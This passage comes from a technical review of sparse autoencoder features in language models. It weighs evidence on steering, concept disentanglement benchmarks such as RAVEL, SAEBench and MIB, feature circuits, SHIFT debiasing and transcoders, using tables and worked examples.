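The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain appeared before any filtering. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, filtering raised the scores by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point, but the order of averaging may also contribute. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the test responses before taking the harmonic mean. For example, if one fluent response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, each scores 0 when scored separately. Averaging first gives ratings of 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency,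 and an overall score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score. The filtered results also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, whereas the other methods were used to steer towards every concept.

The distinction between input and output features still seems sound, since it fits the layer pattern and explains why better detection didn't help. But filtering features by output score probably improves results less than the headline figures suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen got good results mainly by improving the labels. They matched features to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate clamping value for each feature. On several topics, features in Gemma 2 9B then scored about as high as the LoRA result in AxBench, though still below prompting. When they dropped the output score from their selection, it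 made only a modest difference.

They were surprised that features chosen by correlation alone worked so well. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' proof that correlation can't *guarantee* an effect. Tags such as "baseball" may also be easier targets than the old labels, since prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for practical control.

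Feature splitting may also limit what any single feature can do. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest correlation scores was never the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features with directions similar to that of a linear probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests selecting these related features as well.

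### The same feature in many contexts

Even an effective feature may do different things in different texts. The edit always moves the activation vector along the same direction, but its effect on later layers also depends on the rest of the text. To measure how much the effect varies, Hoang and colleagues zeroed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in the logits of all tokens each time. If the resulting vectors of logit changes point in nearly the same direction, the feature has a consistent effect on the output.

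Features can play two roles, named with terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A value-like feature should therefore promote similar tokens each time, while the tokens promoted by a pointer-like feature should depend on what the operation requires.

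The experiments used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The value-like features came from RAVEL, which tests whether the country a model associates with a city can be changed without changing the city's other attributes. To find pointer-like features, the researchers looked for ones active on at least 90% of the examples in a task where the prompt sets the rule. In one task the model had to complete rules with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and in another it had to find which label the prompt had attached to certain words. Ablating nine selected features of the TopK SAE together cut the model's accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

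Individually, very few had a consistent effect. The table combines the three SAEs and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it was selected:

| Pattern of effects across contexts | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Two opposite directions, or several clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Spread over a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
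| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No category fits | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

About 19% of the value-like features had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with 1% of the pointer-like ones. The paper suggests that removing "France" might promote other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

More than half of the features in both groups fit no category, so we can learn little about them from the table. The value-like group is also questionable because the selection procedure picked 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

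If changing a feature affects the logits differently in different texts, that is a problem for steering with a fixed direction, but the feature can still be modular. In a causal model, the effect of one variable usually depends on the others. For example, a high-level model of copying might have a variable for which earlier word to copy, and changing it *should* promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. To test whether a feature plays that role, an experimenter has to predict the effect for each text and check that the edit leaves the high-level model's other variables alone.

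## Do features separate one concept from another?

A feature's effect may vary from text to text, but if the feature represents one concept separately, changing it should not affect unrelated concepts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to test this, *RAVEL* ("Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models"), which covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Hoang and colleagues took their value-like features from this benchmark.

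### Moving Tokyo's country into Paris

A language model that reads the word "Paris" can recall that the city is in France, that it is in Europe and that people there speak French. To test whether a set of features carries only the country, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the features at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", give the country features their Tokyo values and leave the rest alone. The model should now answer "Japan".
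3. Make the same change while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

This is an interchange intervention, and the high-level model behind it has a separate variable for each attribute of the city. Two scores summarize the results over many pairs of entities. Cause is the share of interventions after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute, such as "Japan". Isolation is the share after which it still gives the original value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is their mean:

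Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Leaving the activations unchanged already scores about 50%, because Isolation is then almost perfect and Cause is close to zero. Replacing the whole activation vector lowers Isolation instead, because it changes the other attributes too. A score shows separation only if it is well above what these two strategies achieve.

### Learning which features to move

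An SAE has thousands of features, and someone has to decide which of them carry the country. Differential binary masking learns this choice from the interventions themselves. It gives each feature an adjustable number m and sets the feature to a mixture of its two values:

new value = (1 − σ(m/T)) · base value + σ(m/T) · source value

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose a feature has the value 0 on "Paris" and 4 on "Tokyo", and its m is 0.5. At T = 1 the share is 0.62, so the feature gets the value 2.5. At T = 0.01 the share is almost exactly 1, so the feature gets the Tokyo value of 4. With m = −0.5 at the same temperature, it would get the Paris value of 0. The mixture lets gradient descent adjust each m smoothly at first, and the falling temperature then pushes each share toward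 0 or 1, so that each feature is either kept or replaced.

In the basic version, the training loss covers only the target attribute, usually with a penalty on moving many features. A multi-task version also includes prompts about the other attributes, whose answers should stay the same, so it trains for Isolation as well as Cause. The same method works on neurons, so neurons and SAE features can be selected in the same way and then compared.

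### The original test on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 2,800 entities, using facts that the model already got right 94 to 97% of the time. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on its activation vectors, which have 4,096 entries. They compared these with PCA, masked neurons, DAS and an adversarial probe, which looks for the directions whose removal does the most to stop a linear classifier from predicting an attribute. DAS learns a rotation directly from interchange interventions. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, for entities and for prompt wordings that were not in the training data:

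| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector replaced | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAEs beat PCA, but their average score is no better than doing nothing, because the selected features either affected other attributes too or barely affected the intended one. On new cities, moving the SAE's country features changed the country in 70% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 40%. Moving its language features preserved the other attributes in 92% of cases but changed the language in only 5%. Multi-task DAS changed the country in 66% of cases and preserved the other attributes in 83%.

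This is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Huang and colleagues trained each SAE on 100,000 sentences about one type of entity, a much smaller sample than the 10 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE features with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, so a feature could be chosen only because it correlated with the attribute. They chose the masked neurons by causal effect, which gave the neurons an advantage.

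The benchmark is also hard for the best method, multi-task DAS. On verbs absent from its training data, it changed the past tense in only 1% of cases, and its average for verbs was 49.5%. On new Nobel laureates, it changed the year of the award in 4% of cases. The directions it learns for facts like these may mostly record the training examples.

### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested SAEs more fairly in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used four SAEs that other researchers had trained on general text, and selected features with differential binary masking. They kept only two attributes, country and continent, and 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose location GPT-2 small gives correctly when the prompt includes five examples. Pairing every city with every city gives 1,600 interventions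 for each attribute. The test pairs came from the same 40 cities as the training pairs, so the experiment did not test whether the features generalize to new cities.

One of the SAEs was a TopK SAE from OpenAI, and another was a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom. The company Apollo Research had trained the other two "end to end", with a loss that also penalizes changes in the language model's predictions. One of these also had to preserve the activations in later layers. The scores are again in percent:

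| Features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performed nearly as well as the neurons, and DAS performed far better than both. DAS finds linear directions that separate the two attributes almost perfectly, so an SAE whose features spanned those directions could have done equally well.

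The neurons themselves seem to separate country from continent very little. To change the country in layer 1, the mask moved 89% of the neurons. The country then changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. To change the continent, the mask moved 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same in 97% of cases, but the continent was correct in only 48%. Moving every neuron in the first task and none in the second would give roughly the same results, if slightly under half of the pairs are on the same continent. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with about 95 to 97% accuracy for countries and 49 to 51% for continents. Features that are "as good as neurons" may therefore not separate the two concepts at all.

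Some of the SAEs' reconstructions caused the model to answer incorrectly even without any intervention on their features. Replacing the layer 1 activations with the OpenAI SAE's reconstructions left 95% of the model's answers about the cities correct, but Bloom's SAE left only around half correct, and one Apollo SAE left 1% or less. The same Apollo SAE had a country accuracy of 86% after an intervention, which is hard to reconcile with that result, so its layer 1 results deserve some caution.

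### SAEBench and the results of 2026

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues include a version of RAVEL with newer SAEs and a stronger selection method. They used multi-task masks on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and kept three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They trained each mask on 7,000 examples and tested it on 3,000. As an upper reference point, they trained a rotation and a mask together, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87.

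Matryoshka SAEs scored best at the usual sparsity levels, and every newer design beat the standard ReLU SAE. Unexpectedly, scores were highest with more than 400 active features, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sparser codes force several concepts into each active feature. If so, the sparsity that makes features easy to interpret also makes them harder to change separately.

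They also found that keeping the reconstruction error during the intervention often lowered the score by about 0.02, so they left it out. The score may have dropped because the error for "Paris" still contains information about France, which counteracts the switch to the new country.

SAEBench has two other tests of separation, both based on ablation. One is spurious correlation removal, the classifier test on which Matryoshka SAEs did well. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether ablating the features for one class, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that class more than those for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues consider ablation the stricter kind of test because it removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all the features that represent it, whereas changing a few strong features may be enough to change an answer even when the concept is spread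 over many.

These ablation tests proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when 500 features were ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained longer, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. On artificial data with known features, when many features were ablated, the score for removing unwanted correlations fell as the SAE's quality rose. This weakens one of the earlier arguments for Matryoshka SAEs.

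RAVEL did better. On a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, five repetitions gave an average Disentangle score of 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The Cause score averaged 0.676 and varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Disentangle is the mean of Cause and Isolation, so those two scores must have moved in opposite directions. The balance between them apparently differs each time the mask is trained, so a small difference in Cause alone means little. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because the benchmark needs a real language model with real facts.

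Other scores from 2026 are similar. An SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.717 in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces splitting and absorption in BatchTopK SAEs but leaves their RAVEL scores about the same. A mask can already collect all the features a concept has split into, so these improvements may not raise the score.

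Korznikov and colleagues ran a control in which the encoder kept its random starting weights. At about 160 active features, this SAE scored 0.63, which they call competitive with the 0.72 to 0.74 of fully trained ones. The gap is much larger than the noise Chanin measured, so training helps. But if doing nothing scores about 0.5, the SAE with a random encoder achieves more than half of the fully trained SAEs' improvement over that baseline.

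### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL covers only facts about entities. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to reasoning tasks. It has one track for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task and another for finding causal variables. The tasks are indirect object identification, adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school-level science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

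In the causal-variable track, a participant submits a location in the network and a featurizer, which is any map from activation vectors to features. The evaluation sets the proposed features to their values on a second input and checks whether the output changes as a high-level model predicts. Each input is paired with a fixed second input, which for a multiple-choice question may list the answers in a different order or label them with different letters. These pairs can distinguish features that carry different parts of the model's reasoning. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark, and for indirect object identification it contains names that are not in the public data.

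DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons. This extends Chaudhary and Geiger's result to much larger models and a wider range of tasks, so small models and poor early SAEs can't fully explain why SAE features did badly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on MIB, methods with nonlinear featurizers improved substantially on the earlier results. Some of the relevant structure may therefore be nonlinear, although flexible maps may overfit, as mentioned earlier.

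### How fair the comparisons are

Unlike SAEs, DAS learns from examples of the concept under test. With 512 directions of 4,096 entries each, it also learns about 2 million parameters, compared with 16,384 for a mask over that many SAE features. A gap between DAS and SAEs is therefore unsurprising, and it isn't evidence against using SAEs to find unknown concepts.

The comparison with neurons is harder to dismiss. If neurons and SAE features both get a mask trained on the same examples, the SAE's mask has more parameters, because its dictionary is larger than the layer. The SAE's only disadvantage is reconstruction error, which is a defect of the SAE rather than an artifact of the test. SAEs were supposed to improve on neurons as units, so matching them is disappointing.

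Masks can select a large part of a dictionary, so a good score doesn't mean that one feature carries one concept. When Hoang and colleagues used SAEBench's version of this method on three SAEs of the same size, the masks selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 in the TopK SAE.

These totals exaggerate how much any one intervention changes. If a feature is inactive on both "Paris" and "Tokyo", moving it replaces zero with zero, so training does little to exclude it from the mask unless the penalty is strong. Only 7,715 of the 12,900 features were active in at least eight of the contexts Hoang and colleagues examined. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, about 98% of the OpenAI SAE's features were inactive on a typical city, but the mask for the country moved around 70% of the active ones.

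Causal abstraction allows groups of any size, but a large group can't support the stronger claim that the SAE has a country feature.

Some attributes may also be inseparable in the language model itself. Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language could be separated from continent. Because the methods have different training objectives, their shared failure suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

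A low Isolation score may reflect how the network computes its answers rather than a flaw in the feature. Suppose a network works out a city's language from its country. Changing the country to Japan should then change the language to Japanese, so even a perfect country feature would score poorly. The error would be in RAVEL's high-level model, which treats country and language as separate facts about a city. The answer format creates a similar link. Time zones have names such as "Europe/Moscow", so an edit that changes the continent will often change the first word of the time zone too. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, changing the continent with ordinary DAS also changed the time zone in 62% of cases.

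This objection can't explain the whole shortfall. The joint rotation and mask scored 0.87 on the same facts in SAEBench, and DAS separated country from continent almost perfectly in GPT-2 small. In both cases, it was possible to separate the concepts in the language model much better than the SAE features did.

### Four concepts that vary separately

One way around the problem is to use concepts that have no natural connection. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts:

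- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The grammar labels every sentence, so the researchers knew the correct answers. For example, it labels "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" as active, present tense, positive and about science. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They also created a misleading correlation between science and positive sentiment by including more sentences that combine the two, and varied its strength from 0 to 1.

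They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, including ReLU and TopK SAEs, SpADE (designed for concepts with less regular geometry), and sparse shift autoencoders (which learn from the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences). They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and used linear probes as a supervised comparison.

For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", the study found the feature whose activity correlated with it most. Probes did better than any SAE until the artificial correlation reached about 0.9. Scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 for probes and SpADE, and up to 1 for the shift autoencoders. Moderate correlations in the training data therefore seem to be a smaller problem than one might fear. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so the choice of training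 text mattered less than the design.

The best single feature was still far from a perfect match, and the researchers used two further measures to find out why. For both, they used classifiers to predict the concepts from the SAE's code and measured how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept. With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it matters only for tense, 0.5 if it matters equally for tense and voice, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. Completeness is high if predicting each concept depends on only one feature.

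All the SAEs had high disentanglement, clearly higher than the original activations, meaning that a typical feature responded to one concept. But their completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features. A probe limited to a small number of features generally needed about ten before its performance leveled off, and with ReLU SAEs even 50 were not enough. This feature splitting occurred even for concepts as simple as the past tense.

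### Steering one concept moves the others

High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should change only that feature's concept, perhaps weakly because each feature carries only part of its concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature best correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its maximum activation in the training data, while keeping the reconstruction error. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

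They define a feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in its own concept value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Independence uses the same numerator but divides by the changes that *other* concepts' features cause in this value. Neither measure has an upper limit of 1. The averages below are for training data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of only 0.1:

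| SAE | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma 2 2B, independence | Gemma 2 2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Steering raised the intended value, but a selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in other concepts add up to four times the intended change. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so each changes by roughly half as much as the target on average. At 0.84, the best average in the table, each changes by about 15% as much. Some of this is double counting, because a higher probe score for "past" necessarily means a lower one for "present", and the sum includes both changes.

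A few features did much better than average, so these methods isolate some concepts fairly well. The highest independence score was 1.67, for a shift autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment to 0.9 had no consistent effect. For TopK SAEs, for example, selectivity rose on Gemma and fell on Pythia.

Disentanglement measures when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Steering depends on the feature's decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it. A feature can therefore detect only the past tense while steering with it also pushes the text toward fantasy. Mueller and colleagues connect this with Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that produce it. But choosing features by their gradient instead of their correlation didn't solve the problem, because it made the effects larger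 and the selectivity slightly lower.

The setup has several weaknesses. The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse because around half of their features were active at once, so the TopK results are better evidence about SAEs as people normally use them. The researchers trained the shift autoencoders on the final layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer, which makes the designs harder to compare. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is a strong edit, and weaker edits might be more selective. The generated sentences are much less varied than ordinary text.

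### Effects that add up can still spill over

The side effects do not appear to come from features interfering with each other. Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added the two changes in log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. At strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest training value, the sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every SAE. The researchers call features with this property disjoint.

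Disjoint features need not be selective, and selective features need not be disjoint. The table shows two imaginary networks, each with a "science" feature and a "positive" feature. The numbers are the changes in the log-odds of the two concepts:

| Features raised | Network A: science, positive | Network B: science, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +2, +1 | +2, 0 |
| Positive | +1, +3 | 0, +3 |
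| Both | +3, +4 | +4, +3 |

In network A, the effect of raising both features is exactly the sum of their separate effects, but raising either one changes both concepts. In network B, raising either feature alone changes only its own concept, but raising both doubles the effect of the science feature. Mueller and colleagues' results resemble those of network A.

Additive effects are still useful, because an experimenter who has measured each feature's effect separately can predict the effect of changing several together. They may also be fairly easy to get. An SAE's decoder adds up feature directions, so the joint edit to the activation vector is exactly the sum of the separate edits. If the later layers respond approximately linearly, the effects on the output add up too, even if every feature's direction mixes several concepts.

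Causal abstraction does not require additive effects either. In the "p and q" network, for example, changing p affects the answer only if q is true. The relevant test is whether setting p leaves q unchanged. For concepts that should be unrelated, such as tense and domain, selectivity tests this more closely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't establish that two mechanisms are independent by showing that their features don't interact, and must instead change one mechanism and measure the effect on the other.

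## Causal graphs whose nodes are features

Most of the experiments described so far change features in one layer and measure the effect on the output or on a probe. They don't trace how features in one layer influence features in the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does this for a whole network by building a graph whose nodes are SAE features from every layer and whose edges are estimated causal effects. A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for some behavior. Earlier circuits mostly consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, each of which does many unrelated things.

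### Building a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues studied two language models. For Pythia-70M, they trained SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features. They build a circuit in five steps:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric, such as log P("are") − log P("is").
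2. Run the model on the first prompt and rewrite every activation vector as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but makes each feature and each error a variable that an experimenter can set. Each error vector counts as one node.
3. Estimate each node's indirect effect, which is the change in the metric when that node alone takes the value it has on the second prompt.
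4. Average the effects over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold, ignoring sign.
5. Estimate the edges between these nodes and apply another threshold.

An indirect effect is the result of an interchange intervention on one node. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects with gradients, as in attribution patching. A single gradient gave accurate estimates for most nodes but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between the node's two values. Suppose the metric is ReLU(a − 1) and the node's value a goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the single-gradient estimate is also zero. At ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 0 at three and 1 at seven, so the averaged estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

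An edge's weight measures how much of the metric's change passes directly from one node to a later one. If switching prompts raises the earlier node by 2, each unit of it raises the later node by 0.5, and each unit of the later node raises the metric by 0.3, the edge's weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The calculation holds all nodes in between fixed, so it leaves out influence that passes through them.

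### Agreement across a relative clause

One task was to choose the verb after "The girls that the teacher sees". The correct verb is "have", although the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular. In the paired prompt, "girl" replaces "girls", so the correct verb is "has".

In Pythia's circuit, features in the early layers detect that the subject, "girls", is plural. Other features detect that "that" opens a relative clause and that "sees" ends it. Attention then moves the subject's number to "sees", the last position, where features in the final layers promote plural verb forms. A shorter pathway promotes plural verbs as soon as the model detects a plural noun. Gemma's circuit has the same pathways, plus features that are active throughout a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase inside it.

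The team built a separate circuit for sentences that begin like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. In both models, this circuit shared over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit. The method does not favor such overlap, so the result is good evidence that these features serve the same function in more than one construction.

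The researchers labeled all these features by hand, so they chose a threshold that kept the circuits small, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each circuit accounts for only about a fifth of its model's performance on the task, so the explanation above covers a small part of how the models choose the verb.

### Faithfulness and completeness

This figure of a fifth is the circuit's faithfulness. To compute it, the experimenter sets every node outside the circuit C to its average value and calculates the average metric m(C). If M is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit, with every node at its average,

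faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

For example, if the metric averages 4 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.1 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.7. Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit. It should be close to zero, because a high value means the circuit omits parts that can produce the behavior on their own.

In Marks and colleagues' feature circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance on the agreement tasks, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated performance, while the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These tests used new sentences. They left out the first third of each circuit because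 features in early layers often respond to specific words that the new sentences didn't contain.

The error nodes make the comparison of circuit sizes unfair, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error node in Pythia contains all 512 numbers of an activation vector, whereas a neuron contains one. According to their 2024 preprint, errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance dropped sharply and stayed low however many features they included. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The completeness result is more convincing because ablating a few nodes eliminated performance even with all the errors in place. The features are therefore necessary for the behavior, but they can't produce all of it without the errors.

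The comparison between features and neurons also depends on which neurons are used. Marks and colleagues call any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, even where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Such coordinates did badly in Cunningham and colleagues' ratings. The hidden neurons inside MLP layers might compare better with features, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

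### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The same paper has an experiment in which a person edits a circuit. The task is to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender alone. The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

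Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from each language model and built a circuit for its predictions. One of the researchers then judged whether each feature was relevant to the profession by inspecting the texts that activated it most strongly and its effects on the output. One feature judged irrelevant was active on words about women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The researcher kept a feature for words such as "nurse" and "RN". The team set the irrelevant features to zero, removing 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46. They call the method SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original, biased training set.

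One comparison ablated the same number of random features. Another was a "concept bottleneck", a classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two others used the balanced data to find and ablate the features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. The last was a classifier trained on balanced data. The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

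| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
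| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched the classifier trained on balanced data, though it used no balanced data. The person's choice of features worked about as well as an automatic choice that used balanced data. The researchers also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

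The retraining step gives the best evidence that the features separate the two concepts. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so if gender had remained easy to detect, the new classifier would probably have relied on it again. Its answers matched gender only 52% of the time, while its accuracy on profession rose to 95% for Gemma. The ablation therefore removed most of the usable information about gender but kept that about profession. Removing one concept took dozens of ablations, so this result supports treating a *group* of features as a modular part.

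The experiment covers only two professions and one unwanted concept. For Gemma, the researchers chose the layer where the original classifier generalized worst, to leave the most room for improvement. The concept bottleneck, which needs only a list of keywords, came within five percentage points of SHIFT's profession accuracy on Gemma. SAEBench's version of this experiment is one of the ablation tests that Chanin later found unreliable.

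### Transcoders

Circuits that pass through MLP layers are hard to describe in terms of SAE features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A gradient can estimate how one feature affects another on a given input, but the estimate may differ for other inputs.

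A transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, avoids this problem by taking over the layer's work. Its training loss is an SAE's, with the layer's output as the target. A feature i in one transcoder contributes

fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the score of feature j in a later one at the same position, where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds and eⱼ is the encoder row that detects feature j. Only fᵢ depends on the text. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.3, feature i contributes 0.6 when its value is 2 and 1.2 when its value is 4, whatever the model is reading.

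Evidence is mixed on whether transcoders, which replace a layer's computation, perform as well as SAEs, which reconstruct its output. The Gemma Scope transcoders did worse than SAEs, but Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for FLUX.1, an image generator. With identical architectures and training, transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs in all six comparisons.

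### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) extended this approach with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. This shortens the resulting graphs, because many features in ordinary transcoders only repeat and strengthen one from the layer before. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer.

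Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a *replacement model*. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To explain the original model's response to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the error at every layer and position and fixing the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

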